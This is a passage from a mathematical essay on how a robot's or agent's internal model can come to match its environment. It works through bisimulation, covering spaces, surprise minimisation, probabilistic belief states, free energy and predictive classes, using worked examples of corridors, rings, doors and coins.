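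For these two rings, a homomorphism works as well as a bisimulation. But there is no homomorphism in either direction between a ring of eight places and a ring of twelve, each with a green place every four steps. Eight moves right lead back to the start in the first ring, so under a homomorphism to the second they would also have to lead back to the start there, which they do not. Twelve moves right rule out a homomorphism from the second ring to the first in the same way. The two rings are still bisimilar, through the relation that pairs places at the same distance to the right of a green one.

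Weinstein and LaValle (2024), in *Equivalent Environments and Covering Spaces for Robots*, study such ambiguities in continuous spaces. They are motivated by loop closure, the problem of recognising when a robot has returned to a place it visited earlier. They count two environments as equivalent if, from given starting points, every control signal, however long, gives the same readings in both.

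Their basic example is a circle and an infinite line. Wrapping the line around the circle sends each point of the line to a point of the circle. If the sensor reading at each point of the line equals the reading at its image, a robot moving along the line sees the circle's pattern repeat forever. So a robot on a circle can never rule out that it is on a line, whatever its sensor measures. But on a line with a single green spot, a robot that keeps moving right passes green at most once, so it could not mistake the line for a circle that it keeps going around.

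The wrapping is an example of a covering map, which takes one space onto another so that small neighbourhoods match exactly, although points far apart may land on the same spot. Weinstein and LaValle prove, under mild conditions on the control signals and on which points the robot can reach, that any covering space of an environment can be given a sensor and a rule of movement that make the two equivalent. Two environments can also be equivalent when both cover a third or a third covers both, provided the movements and readings agree. The rings of eight and twelve are a discrete example of both cases, since they both wrap round the ring of four and a ring of twenty-four wraps round each of them.

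One of the robots Weinstein and LaValle discuss senses only the directions in which the distance to the nearest wall jumps, and it builds a tree-shaped map of its surroundings from these. If it circles an obstacle, it can keep adding the same regions to the tree as new ones indefinitely. The robot's designers solved this by letting it drop pebbles. Pebbles also let a robot tell the two rings apart. If it drops a pebble at place 1 and moves four places to the right, it finds the pebble again in the ring of four but not in the ring of eight. The pebble changes the environment's set of states and adds an action, and the enlarged systems are not bisimilar. Weinstein and LaValle leave open whether their theory can accommodate pebbles elegantly.

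They also use a robot to prove a result in topology, that no space covers both of two particular networks of paths. In one network, a robot that never turns back halfway along a path can go round a loop forever and meet only four-way junctions, while in the other it must eventually meet a three-way junction. A robot that can sense junctions can therefore tell the networks apart, which would be impossible if one space covered both.

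Covering maps do not account for every equivalence. For example, a circle is equivalent to the surface of a cylinder if the sensor ignores height and the robot's motion around the cylinder matches its motion around the circle, but a covering map cannot collapse the cylinder's height. Weinstein and LaValle give another equivalent pair for which no suitable map of any kind exists. They prove, however, that two environments are equivalent if and only if there is a bisimulation between them, assuming that the robot can carry out any two control signals one after the other. The proof uses the relation that pairs the points reached by the same signal, as in the discrete case.

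### When bisimilar systems are isomorphic

Weinstein and colleagues remark that bisimilar systems are isomorphic if both are "minimal in some sense". Two deterministic systems are isomorphic if their starting states are bisimilar, every state in each system can be reached from that system's starting state by some sequence of actions, and neither system contains two different states that are bisimilar to each other.

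To prove it, take a bisimulation R that pairs the starting states.

1. Every state has a partner. Some sequence of actions leads to it from the start, and the same sequence in the other system leads to a state that R pairs with it.
2. No state has two partners. If R paired x with both y and z, then y would be bisimilar to x and x to z, so y and z would be bisimilar to each other. By minimality, they are the same state.
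3. R therefore pairs the states one to one. The state that follows x under an action has as its partner the state that follows x's partner under that action, which is the equation for a homomorphism. R is thus an isomorphism, and it preserves readings because every bisimulation does.

The ring of eight fails the minimality condition, because places 1 and 5 are bisimilar. The condition that every state be reachable also matters. Suppose the corridor has a fifth place, painted red, that no move from the other four leads to. All five places differ in behaviour, and a robot with a four-state copy of the corridor will never make a wrong prediction, but its memory is not isomorphic to the environment.

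Suppose that a robot's memory is bisimilar to its environment, that no two memory states are bisimilar to each other, and that every memory state is reachable. By the proof above, the memory is then isomorphic to the part of the environment that the robot can reach, with bisimilar places merged. Weinstein and colleagues also show that the robot can test for the bisimulation by checking whether its internal state always determines the current sensor reading.

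## How an agent could reach a match from the inside

For this check, the robot needs a table with one entry for each of its internal states. The first time it is in a state, it enters the current reading. If it is later in the same state and gets a different reading, its internal state does not determine what it senses. Weinstein and colleagues call this a surprise, and intend it as an all-or-nothing counterpart of the surprise that organisms minimise according to the free-energy principle, a theory of the brain. The robot needs no outside view for this check, because the table contains only internal states and readings.

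The robot that remembers only its last reading fails almost at once. On the run described earlier, from place 3 to the green end, it got white readings and then a green one while in the same memory state, W.

For the exact definition, fix a starting pair (x₀, ι₀), and let x(p) and ι(p) be the states of the environment and the agent after a sequence of actions p. The starting pair is surpriseless if

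ι(p) = ι(q) implies h(x(p)) = h(x(q)) for all sequences of actions p and q.

The definition leaves open which reading goes with which internal state. If a robot's memory is a copy of the ring that starts one place away from the robot's true position, the pair is still surpriseless, because each memory state always goes with the same place. In the corridor, however, a wrong start causes a surprise. Suppose the robot is at place 2 and its copy of the corridor is in state 1. A move left takes the robot to place 1 and leaves the memory in state 1, which has now been paired with both white and green. From then on the memory matches the robot's position, so if the robot clears its table at this point, it will never have another surprise.

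A robot can find a surprise at any time, but a finite run without one doesn't prove that none will come. The definition also compares all sequences from the same start, whereas a robot goes through only one. This matters less if there are finitely many reachable pairs and the robot can get from any of them to any other. Then a robot that moves at random will, with probability one, eventually visit every pair and find any surprise there is.

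### From no surprises to a bisimulation

Weinstein and colleagues prove that if the coupled system is strongly connected, meaning that some sequence of actions leads from each state to every other, then a starting pair is surpriseless exactly when x₀ and ι₀ are bisimilar. They liken the result to the good regulator theorem of 1970, according to which a good controller must be a model of what it controls.

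The condition is too strong if read literally, because the paper defines the coupled system's states as all pairs of an environment state and an internal state.

1. Take any two environment states x and x′ and any internal state ι. By strong connection, the robot can reach both (x, ι) and (x′, ι) from the start.
2. If the starting pair is surpriseless, then h(x) = h(x′), so the sensor gives the same reading everywhere.

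In an environment with two colours, the theorem would therefore hold only because both of its sides were always false. The condition excludes even a robot whose memory is a perfect copy of the corridor and starts in the state that matches the robot's place, because this robot can never be at place 1 with its memory in state 3.

The paper's proof supports a more useful theorem, which assumes only that every internal state is reachable, meaning that each one is ι(p) for some p. Under this assumption, the starting pair is surpriseless if and only if some assignment h′ of readings to internal states makes x₀ and ι₀ bisimilar.

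For one direction, suppose the starting pair is surpriseless. Let h′(ι) be the reading the robot receives whenever it is in ι. This reading exists because ι is reachable, and it is unique because there are no surprises. Let R contain all pairs (x(p), ι(p)). R contains the starting pair, which is the pair for the empty sequence. If R contains a pair, it also contains the pair that follows under any action. By the choice of h′, the two states in each pair have the same reading. Therefore, R is a bisimulation.

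For the other direction, suppose that R is a bisimulation that pairs x₀ with ι₀, and that p and q lead to the same internal state ι. Then R pairs ι with both x(p) and x(q), so both have the reading h′(ι), and there is no surprise.

We need reachability only to give every internal state a reading. We could drop even this condition by giving unreachable states any reading we like.

The theorem has a consequence for robots whose internal rule φ uses the sensor. In a surpriseless system the reading h(x) always equals h′(ι), so

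φ(ι, u, h(x)) = φ(ι, u, h′(ι)).

A robot with a complete table could switch off its sensor, look up each reading instead, and go through exactly the same internal states. It could also run through a course of action without moving, which is what Craik thought an internal model was for.

### A log that knows nothing

A robot can be surpriseless without having learned anything. Suppose its internal state is a log of the actions it has taken so far. Different sequences of actions produce different logs, so in a deterministic environment each log can go with only one reading. The log is therefore surpriseless in every such environment, and by the theorem it is bisimilar to whichever one the robot is in, the corridor or the ring. Weinstein and colleagues prove this for a log of actions and observations, and the same argument covers actions alone.

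The log's rule is to add the latest action to the end of the list, whatever the environment. Only the readings that h′ assigns to the lists distinguish the corridor from the ring. For a robot that starts at place 1, for example, the list "left" has the reading green in the corridor and white in the ring. The theorem guarantees that a suitable h′ exists, but not that the robot has it. After ten moves the robot has filled eleven entries of an infinite table. No list comes up twice in a single run, so these entries will never help the robot predict a reading, and it could not have failed the check.

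Weinstein and colleagues conclude that, without surprises, the agent's present state determines what it will observe after any course of action. This is true of the log, but only someone with the complete table could work out those observations. A robot whose memory is a four-state copy of the corridor can complete its table in three moves by going right from place 1, and can then predict every later reading.

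According to the abstract of the 2024 paper, minimising surprise leads to an internal model isomorphic to the environment. The log is a counterexample if the agent only minimises surprise. The theorems behind the claim also require the agent to use as few internal states as possible, and I think the most interesting part of the paper is how these two requirements work together.

### Merging the entries of the log

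The log becomes useful once the robot merges equivalent lists. Merging is safe if the equivalence relation meets two conditions. It must be sufficient, meaning that merged states stay merged whenever the robot takes the same action in both. It must also be a refinement of the relation "same reading", meaning that it never merges states with different readings. Weinstein and colleagues call the coarsest sufficient refinement of a relation E the minimal sufficient refinement, because it makes the fewest distinctions.

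In a deterministic system, the coarsest sufficient refinement of E merges s and t exactly when every sequence of actions, including the empty one, leads from s and t to E-equivalent states. This relation refines E because the sequence may be empty. It is sufficient because putting an action a before any sequence gives another sequence, so a takes merged states to merged states. If any other sufficient refinement merges two states, every sequence of actions leads from them to states that it also merges, and these are E-equivalent because it refines E. It therefore merges only pairs that this relation also merges, which makes this relation the unique coarsest sufficient refinement. Weinstein and colleagues prove this in the 2022 paper with a longer argument that uses the lattice of all equivalence relations.

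They also show that uniqueness can fail if an action is unavailable in some states. In their example, a single action leads from state 0 to state 3 and from state 2 to state 4, and is unavailable elsewhere. States 0, 1 and 2 look the same, while 3 and 4 look different from them and from each other. States 0 and 2 must be in separate classes, but state 1 has no moves, so it can join either of them. An agent in this environment could therefore group the states in two different ways, both using four classes.

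The result also depends on the agent's body. The 2022 paper describes a corridor of five places that smells bad at both ends. A robot that can step left or right has to distinguish all five places. A robot that can only turn round or step forward has ten states, because it can face either way in each place, and these merge into five classes. For example, the two states in which the robot is one step from the end it faces form one class. This robot can never tell the two ends apart, and its merged system is not isomorphic to that of the robot that steps left or right.

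Now apply the construction to the log. Start from the relation that counts two lists of actions as equivalent if they end with the same reading, which the robot can find out by trying them from the same start. Write pr for the sequence p followed by r. The coarsest sufficient refinement merges p and q exactly when

h(x(pr)) = h(x(qr)) for every sequence of actions r.

This is also the condition for merging the places x(p) and x(q) in the environment, so the map that sends each class of lists to the class of the place where they end is one-to-one. The map covers the whole environment if the environment is strongly connected, and it preserves actions because adding an action to a list moves its end place by the same action. The merged log is then isomorphic to the merged environment. Weinstein and colleagues prove this for any equivalence relation on the environment's states, so the robot could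 just as well start from a distinction between dangerous and safe places, if it can detect the danger.

The merged log is also the smallest surpriseless memory. Suppose two lists, p and q, lead some surpriseless agent to the same internal state. The readings then agree, so the same action leads to the same next internal state, and the readings agree again. This continues for any further actions, so the construction merges p and q. Each reachable internal state therefore belongs to one class of lists, and the agent has at least as many internal states as there are classes. In the corridor, some sequence of moves will surprise a robot with three internal states. A surpriseless robot with exactly four reachable internal states has an isomorphic copy.

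### One marked place is enough

The merged log is isomorphic to the environment if no two environment states are bisimilar. No two states are bisimilar in a strongly connected environment if some reading occurs in exactly one state and no action takes two different states to the same state, by the one-mark result from the previous section.

The proof compares two states by following the shortest route from the nearer one to the mark and making the same moves from the other. For places 3 and 4 of the corridor, these are the two leftward moves that distinguished them in partition refinement. In the ring, places 2 and 4 are equally close to the green place. Moving left from 2 reaches it, but moving left from 4 leads to 3.

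The condition on actions keeps the two paths from meeting on the way. If every action can be undone, as in the ring, different paths under the same actions never meet.

The condition on meeting paths is sufficient but not necessary. For example, if the corridor had a button that returned the robot to place 1 from anywhere, pressing it at place 3 or place 4 would lead to the same place, which violates the condition. The robot could still tell places 3 and 4 apart by moving left twice.

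Weinstein and colleagues apply the result to a robot arm with three joints, each of which can turn one degree at a time in either direction. This gives six actions and 360³ (about 47 million) positions, minus those that obstacles rule out. If an obstacle blocks a turn, the arm stays where it is. The only sensor produces a "click" in one position and nothing elsewhere.

The arm meets all the conditions:

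- It can get from any reachable position to any other, because the opposite turn undoes every successful turn.
- The click occurs in only one position.
- Two different positions remain different if a turn succeeds from both, and if an obstacle blocks the turn from one of them, the arm stands still there.

The merged log is therefore isomorphic to the system of all positions the arm can reach. In principle, the arm can build this structure without a camera or a sense of touch.

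A click can carry information about obstacles, but only through which sequences of turns end in a click. Suppose the arm starts in the click position and makes ten one-degree turns of one joint in one direction, then ten back. With nothing in the way, it clicks after the tenth turn back. If an obstacle stops it at seven degrees, it clicks after the seventh turn back and ends three degrees past the click position.

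The robot cannot verify from the inside that its mark is unique. If there were two click positions and all their surroundings behaved alike, the robot would build the same internal system as it would with one. It can therefore count only on a copy of the environment with bisimilar states merged.

### From a theorem to a method

The construction merges the nodes of an infinite tree that contains every sequence of actions the robot could take. In a footnote to the 2024 paper, Weinstein and colleagues say that the construction is not computationally feasible and call it a "theoretical doorway" to designing algorithms.

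A finite part of the tree is enough if the robot can return to its starting place and knows that its environment has at most n states, where n is at least 2. It can reach every state within n − 1 moves, and one more move shows where each action leads. At most n − 2 further moves reveal any difference between two states, by the argument for partition refinement, so sequences of 2n − 2 moves are enough. In the corridor, that means 64 runs of six moves each.

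Trying every sequence of turns soon becomes infeasible. Without obstacles, the robot arm needs 540 turns to reach the position farthest from the click position, and the number of sequences of that length has 421 digits. A good algorithm would try only some of them, but the theorem doesn't show which ones to try.

In the 2022 paper, Weinstein and colleagues tested an algorithm that moves at random and records each reading, the action that followed and the next reading. If the same reading and action have led to two different next readings, it randomly splits the states with the original reading into two halves and gives each half its own reading. If two readings have led to the same results often enough, it merges them.

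The researchers tested the algorithm in a simulated maze with 15 states, where a mouse goes left or right at each junction and finds cheese at some of the ends. At first the readings distinguished only cheese from no cheese. Over 20 runs, the algorithm needed 364 steps on average to find the coarsest sufficient refinement. They left open the problem of finding an algorithm that provably works.

The algorithm splits a reading by dividing the environment's own states into two sets, and from then on the mouse's reading depends on which set the current state is in. A program that simulates the maze can supply this information, but a real robot cannot make its sensor distinguish two white places by labelling them differently. The experiment therefore shows how an agent could acquire a better sensor, whereas the robot in the corridor has to keep the sensor it has and improve its memory.

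Weinstein and colleagues call both the assumptions and the conclusions of their 2024 paper "very strong". They consider perfect sufficiency unrealistic and the resulting similarity stronger than most applications need. They suggest, among other things, minimising surprise only about what matters for the agent's goals.

The group's later work has moved somewhat away from the original aim. Sakcak and colleagues look for the smallest internal system that can carry out a given plan, and point out that a robot may be able to choose the right actions without predicting its sensor readings.

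In *G-systems and 4E Cognitive Science*, Weinstein (2025) criticises the division into external and internal systems that the 2024 theorems rely on. The supposedly external states depend heavily on the agent's body. If the robot arm gained a fourth joint, its set of positions would change completely, and the model has no way to relate the new set to the old one. An isomorphic copy of the old positions might then be of little use, even though nothing in the room had moved. Weinstein proposes describing the body and its surroundings with separate rules that interact through shared quantities such as forces, so that the same body can be placed in different surroundings.

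*Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* (Alshammari and Bennis, 2026) extends the framework to several agents that exchange messages. Each agent's internal state is a Kripke structure, which consists of possible worlds, the facts that hold in each, and a record of which worlds the agent cannot tell apart. The agent predicts its next observation and compares the prediction with what it receives. It registers a contradiction only if the error exceeds a threshold in enough of its recent steps, and it can then revise its beliefs.

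This design tolerates occasional surprises and measures how quickly the agents recover after a fault or an attack, so it suits a changing environment better than a criterion that allows no surprises. However, the agents start with a vocabulary of facts about the world, whereas the 2024 paper was meant to explain how a match could arise without built-in meanings.

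## Random and partly hidden environments

If chance plays a part in a robot's environment, the robot cannot avoid surprises in the all-or-nothing sense of the last section. Suppose the corridor floor is slippery, and one move in ten fails and leaves the robot where it was. A robot that knows it is at place 2 and moves left will then see green nine times in ten and white otherwise. An internal state can at best determine the probability of each reading, so a criterion for a match has to compare probabilities.

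### Probabilistic bisimulation

In a random environment, probabilities replace the rule f and the sensor map h. Let p(x′ | x, u) be the probability that action u takes state x to state x′, and let p(y | x) be the probability of reading y in state x. Such a system is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Planning researchers usually add a reward for each move, which isn't needed here.

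Kim Larsen and Arne Skou extended bisimulation to random systems around 1990. For a POMDP, a probabilistic bisimulation is an equivalence relation under which any two equivalent states x₁ and x₂ meet two conditions:

- p(y | x₁) = p(y | x₂) for every reading y, and
- p(C | x₁, u) = p(C | x₂, u) for every action u and every class C of equivalent states.

Here p(C | x, u) is the total probability that action u takes x to some member of C. To compare the states of two systems, we treat the systems as a single system that contains the states of both.

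The second condition adds up probabilities within a class because it makes no difference which of several equivalent states the robot ends up in. Suppose the rings of eight and four places have the same slippery floor, but the larger ring also has a fault that sometimes drops the robot four places beyond where it was heading. The place it was heading for and the place where it lands are equivalent, so every place in the larger ring is still bisimilar to its image in the smaller one.

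Bisimulation requires the probabilities to agree exactly. If moves succeed 900 times in 1,000 in one ring and 899 times in 1,000 in the other, no place in one is bisimilar to any place in the other, even though a robot would need hundreds of thousands of moves to detect the difference. Bisimulation distances relax this requirement.

Partition refinement works much as before, except that a round now splits a class if, under some action, two of its members have different probabilities of moving into some class. In the slippery corridor, the splits are the same as on the dry floor.

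Ay and Löhr (2015), in *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent*, use a similar construction to make sense of the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea of an animal's Umwelt, the part of the world that it can perceive and affect. They start with the distinctions between world states that the sensor makes directly. Each further step distinguishes states that differ in their probability of reaching some set picked out by an earlier step. They prove that this produces the smallest collection of distinctions that fits both the sensor and the effects of each action. With infinitely many states, they work with sets of states and not just with classes, because classes alone can lose information. They contrast an outside observer's view with the agent's own view, which contains fewer distinctions. Under some technical assumptions, one can simplify the dynamics of the world without changing what goes on inside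 the agent.

### A coin toss that nobody can see

Some differences between states are real to an outside observer but never affect what the agent sees. Suppose a robot stands in front of two closed doors and can only wait. In world A, a hidden coin toss during the first step decides which door will open, and that door opens during the second step. In world B, nothing happens during the first step, and the toss happens as the door opens. In both worlds, the open door then stays open.

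| Time | State in world A | State in world B | What the robot sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A0 | B0 | Both doors closed |
| 1 | AL or AR, probability 1/2 each | B1 | Both doors closed |
| 2 and later | L or R, probability 1/2 each | L or R, probability 1/2 each | Left or right door open |

The robot's readings have the same probabilities in both worlds. The starting states are nevertheless not bisimilar:

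1. L and R give different readings, so they belong to different classes.
2. The probability of entering the class of L is 1 from AL, 0 from AR and 1/2 from B1. These three states therefore belong to different classes as well.
3. B0 leads to the class of B1 with probability 1, and A0 leads there with probability 0.

In world A, as in the faulty drinks machine, a choice is made too early. The customer at that machine could discover this by pressing a button that no longer worked, but the robot at the doors has no way to find out about the early toss. The two worlds differ only under a test that the robot can't carry out, which is to copy a world after the first step and let both copies run. The same door would always open in both copies of world A, while different doors would open half of the time in two copies of world B.

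The difference disappears if we compare probability distributions over states instead of individual states. After one step, world A is in AL or AR with equal probability. This distribution gives the same predictions as being in B1 with certainty, namely closed doors now and an even chance for each door next. After two steps, the distributions are the same.

### Belief states

A robot that cannot see the state of its environment can keep track of how probable each state is. Its belief state b is a probability distribution over the hidden states, given everything it has done and observed so far. When it takes action u and then receives reading y, it updates the belief in two steps. It first works out where the action may have led,

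b⁻(x′) = Σₓ p(x′ | x, u) b(x),

and then uses Bayes' rule to take account of the reading,

b′(x′) = p(y | x′) b⁻(x′) / Σ_z p(y | z) b⁻(z).

The denominator is the probability that the robot gave to the reading before receiving it. Dividing by this probability makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the robot knows the layout of the slippery corridor but not its position, and considers all four places equally likely. It sees white, moves left and sees white again.

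| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first white reading | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| After moving left, before the next reading | 3/10 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/30 |
| After the second white reading | 0 | 10/21 | 10/21 | 1/21 |

The robot can be at place 4 only if it started there and slipped, so this is now the least likely of the three white places. If the second reading had been green, the robot would have known it was at place 1. On a dry floor it could never lose its place after that, but here it can. If it moves right and sees white, it is certainly at place 2. But if it moves right once more, it sees white again whether or not it slips, and it can no longer tell place 2 from place 3.

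The new belief depends only on the old belief, the action and the reading, so belief states form an internal system with a deterministic rule φ(b, u, y), even though the environment is random. They also contain everything in the history that helps with prediction. Two histories that lead to the same belief give the same probabilities for all future readings, so the robot can forget how it got there. (Researchers have also looked for belief states in transformers, the neural networks behind language models, and found them.)

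The corridor has four states, but a belief about it consists of four numbers that can take many values. The internal system therefore cannot be a simple copy of the corridor, even when the robot knows the corridor perfectly.

### Free energy and the brain as a copy

People who study the brain disagree about how far such a system copies its environment. According to predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects itself when the predictions fail. In the mathematical version, the agent implicitly has a generative model, a POMDP with hidden states of its own. The environment is another POMDP, called the generative process. Let s stand for the hidden states in the agent's model, y for all the readings so far, P for the probabilities that the model assigns, and Q for the agent's current belief about s. The agent tries to make the free energy as small as possible:

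F(Q) = E_Q[log Q(s) − log P(y, s)] = D(Q ‖ P(s | y)) − log P(y).

E_Q is the average under Q. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if Q is the exact Bayesian belief P(s | y) and positive otherwise. Changing Q to reduce the free energy therefore brings the agent's belief closer to what Bayes' rule requires under its own model, but that model may still be wrong.

*A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* describes the two sides of the dispute. Philosophers such as Jakob Hohwy have taken the agent's model to reproduce the structure of the environment. Karl Friston and others have argued that, if a suitable map links internal states to external ones, minimising free energy synchronises the two, so that the internal states mirror the external ones. By contrast, Andy Clark has argued for "action-oriented" models that leave out much of the world's structure, and several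 groups have built simulated agents for which such models are enough. A bacterium, for example, might find food by tracking only whether the concentration of sugar is rising. Standard accounts of the theory now accept that the model's hidden states may not be isomorphic to those of the environment.

The formula for the free energy supports Clark's view on this point. When Q is exact, the free energy equals −log P(y), so the model's structure matters only through the probabilities it gives to the readings. The models of worlds A and B give the same probabilities, so a robot in world A that uses a model of world B has a free energy of log 2 once the door has opened, the same as a robot with a perfect copy of world A. Nothing the first robot observes could lead it to add the missing states, and a preference for small models would count against adding them.

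Some wrong models do raise the free energy. Suppose a machine tosses a coin once and then shows the result forever, while the robot's model assumes a fresh toss at every step. Even with exact inference, the robot's free energy grows by log 2 with each reading and reaches about 6.9 after ten. With the right model, it would stay at log 2, or about 0.7, from the first reading on. The theory therefore also needs ways to change the model, such as choosing between candidate models or adding and removing hidden variables.

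### Three ways to compare a model with its environment

The same paper considers three definitions of how a model and its environment should be related when free energy is as low as possible.

One candidate criterion, probabilistic bisimulation, matches the hidden states directly. The paper rejects it as too strict, because an action-oriented model need not reproduce the random transitions of the real environment. For example, a robot in world A with a model of world B would fail this test, although no observation could ever count against that model.

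Another approach is to compare belief states. Every POMDP gives rise to a process whose states are beliefs, where each action leads to new beliefs with probabilities that depend on the possible readings. But this process averages over the readings and does not display them, so we can put all the beliefs of any two such processes into a single class. Every action leads from that class back to itself with probability 1, so both processes pass the test. A belief about doors then matches a belief about corridors. The one-state agent had the same problem, since it was a homomorphic image of every environment. The paper calls the condition too loose and credits Nathaniel Virgo with noticing the problem.

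The third definition, which the paper prefers, compares distributions over hidden states together with the readings they predict. A distribution w gives reading y the probability

p(y | w) = Σₓ w(x) p(y | x),

and an action u turns w into the distribution with the values Σₓ p(x′ | x, u) w(x). A distribution over the environment's states matches one over the model's states if the two predict the same readings with the same probabilities, and if the distributions that follow them under any action match too. Worlds A and B pass this test, and so can a model that is much simpler than its environment.

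However, this definition is also too loose, because it never uses the readings to update the distributions. Suppose one machine tosses a coin once and another tosses it afresh at every step. If heads and tails start out equally likely, the two machines match, because the distribution and the predicted probability of heads stay at one half for both. But the first machine shows the same side forever, while the second switches sides half of the time. A predictive brain would have good reason to prefer one model to the other, since the free energy is about 6.9 with one and 0.7 with the other.

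Conditioning on each reading fixes the definition. Two distributions match if they give every reading the same probability, and if they still match after a Bayesian update on any reading that can occur, followed by any action. After one reading of heads, the first machine is certain to show heads again and the second is not, so the machines no longer match under the new definition, though worlds A and B still do. The new condition holds exactly when every sequence of readings has the same probability in both systems, whatever the sequence of actions.

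### When a reading gives away the next state

In a POMDP, the reading depends only on the present state, and given that state and the action, it is independent of the next state. Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *From monoliths to modules*, use a more general system called a transducer, which specifies the joint probability p(y, x′ | x, u) of an output y and a next state x′, given the present state x and an input u. They call the probabilities of all output sequences, given all input sequences, an interface. They prove that a transducer can produce a given interface if and only if later inputs do not influence earlier outputs.

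For a transducer, the two conditions of probabilistic bisimulation have to become one. Equivalent states x₁ and x₂ must satisfy

p(y, C | x₁, u) = p(y, C | x₂, u) for every action u, outcome y and class C.

We can see why by adding a lamp to the two doors. Just before one of them opens, the lamp flashes "left" or "right", each with probability 1/2. The door it indicates opens if the lamp's wiring is straight, and the other door opens if the wiring is crossed.

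| Wiring | Flash left, left door | Flash left, right door | Flash right, left door | Flash right, right door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Crossed | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

With either straight or crossed wiring, each flash has probability 1/2 and each door has probability 1/2, so the two wirings would count as equivalent if we checked outcomes and next classes separately. But a robot that knew the wiring would know after the flash which door was about to open, and merging the two states would destroy this knowledge. Under the joint condition, the two states are not equivalent. In a POMDP the separate conditions are enough, because p(y, C | x, u) is p(y | x) times p(C | x, u).

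With the joint condition, merging states and mapping one system onto another again come to the same thing, as they did for deterministic systems. A reduction is a map m from the states of one transducer onto those of a smaller one, with probabilities p′, such that

p′(y, z | m(x), u) = Σ p(y, x′ | x, u), where the sum runs over all x′ with m(x′) = z.

The left-hand side is the same for all states with the same image, so the right-hand side must be too. This is the joint condition for the classes of states that share an image. Conversely, if some classes satisfy the joint condition, we can use the equation to define a smaller transducer with these classes as its states and the same interface as the original.

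Boyd and colleagues study another way to simplify a model, by splitting it into parts. Their example is a surfer who must track both the waves and the other surfers. Suppose there are two parts with ten hidden states each, and the first affects the second only through outputs that the agent can see. If the agent's beliefs about the two parts start out independent, they stay independent, so it can keep two separate beliefs over ten states each instead of one belief over a hundred joint states. An internal system could then match the environment part by part. Their theory does not yet cover parts that influence each other in a loop.

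### Smaller models and negative probabilities

Merging all bisimilar states does not always produce the smallest model with a given interface. World A has five states, no two of which are bisimilar, so merging leaves it unchanged. World B has the same interface but only four states. Two models with no bisimilar states left to merge may therefore not be isomorphic, even though no agent could tell them apart. This never happens with deterministic systems in which every state is reachable from the start.

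If we allow negative probabilities, some models become smaller still. Suppose a machine deals two cards, each red or black, and announces their colours. The robot can then turn over either the left card or the right card, after which the machine collects both and deals again. An ordinary model needs one state for each of the four hands and another for the moment before the deal. It cannot treat one hand as a random mixture of others, because the announcement makes the colour of each card certain. But we can combine the predictions for three of the hands to get those for the fourth, which has two black cards:

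| Hand | Weight | Probability that the left card is red | Probability that the right card is red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, black | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| Black, red | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red, red | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted total | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The totals are correct for two black cards. Since the robot can turn over only one card per deal, they cover everything it could find out before the next deal. A model with four states instead of five therefore gives the right probability for every sequence of readings. Bisimulation can't make this reduction because it merges only states with identical predictions, and the reduction depends on a linear relation among several states with different predictions.

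Weights that add up to one but may be negative are called quasi-probabilities. If we allow them, linear algebra can remove every redundancy of this kind from a finite model. But we can no longer run the model as a simulation of hidden events, because we would have to draw the hand with two red cards with probability −1. We can still use the model to calculate the probabilities of readings, but its hidden states no longer describe anything that could happen, so it is hard to see how they could mirror the states of an environment.

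### Predictive classes

World A has another drawback as a model for an agent's memory. After the first step, the memory would have to be in AL or AR, but nothing the agent has observed determines which. A random choice would be wrong half the time. An agent can only use information from its own past. A memory is predictive if its state provides no information about future readings beyond what the history of actions and readings already provides. A memory built like world B is predictive, and so are belief states.

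Two histories belong to the same predictive class if they give the same probabilities for all future readings under every future course of action. This is the Myhill–Nerode construction with probabilities in place of accept-or-reject verdicts. The classes can serve as the states of an internal system, because two histories in the same class remain in the same class as each other when the robot takes the same action and gets the same reading after each. James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced the idea in 1989 for processes without actions. Nix Barnett and Crutchfield extended it to systems with inputs in 2015 and called the resulting machine the ε-transducer.

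In 2001, Michael Littman and Richard Sutton proposed a closely related idea, predictive state representations, in which the agent's state is a list of probabilities for a few tests. A test is a sequence of actions together with the readings that might follow. Between the deal and the turn of a card, two tests are enough, "turn the left card and see red" and "turn the right card and see red". The agent updates its list by conditional probability. After action u and reading y, the new probability of a test is the old probability of getting y and then passing the test, divided by the old probability of getting y. Every number in the list is about something the agent could try, so the list makes no reference to hidden states of the environment.

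All predictive memories that produce the same interface reduce to the same system. If we remove the states such a memory never enters and merge any remaining states that are bisimilar, the result is isomorphic to the system of predictive classes.

1. Suppose the memory can be in state r after history h. Since r adds nothing to h, future readings have the same probabilities given r as they have given h. Each memory state therefore belongs to exactly one predictive class.
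2. Suppose r and r′ belong to the same class. Under any action u, they give each reading y the same probability. Whichever state the memory enters next, it belongs to the class of the history extended by u and y, and this class is the same for r and r′. So r and r′ meet the joint condition, and they are bisimilar.
3. Conversely, bisimilar states give the same probabilities for all future readings, so they belong to the same predictive class.

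The second step requires the joint condition on outcomes and next classes. With separate conditions, we would also have to merge straight and crossed wiring, and the theorem would be false.

Belief states usually contain distinctions that this merging removes. In the ring of eight places with green at 1 and 5, a robot may be certain that it is at place 1, certain that it is at place 5, or undecided between them. These three beliefs lead to the same predictions, so they belong to one predictive class.

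The theorem supports part of the claim that a predictive brain becomes a copy of its environment. Two agents with the same interface may explain their readings by completely different hidden states, but if both predict perfectly, their memories have the same structure once we merge states that give the same predictions. This is the structure of what an agent can learn from its readings, and the environment itself may have a different structure.

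A perfect predictor can need many more internal states than its environment has. Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and a robot initially considers both equally likely. The environment has two hidden states, one for each bias, and never switches between them. The robot's predictions depend on how many more heads than tails it has seen. It gives heads a probability of 50% at the start, 52% after one head and about 54% after two, and each further head moves the probability closer to 60%. Each possible lead, whether for heads or tails, is a separate predictive class, so a perfect predictor needs infinitely many internal states. A robot that stops counting at a lead of 20 will predict almost as well, although its memory no longer matches the predictive classes.

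## How predictive accuracy differs from a structural match

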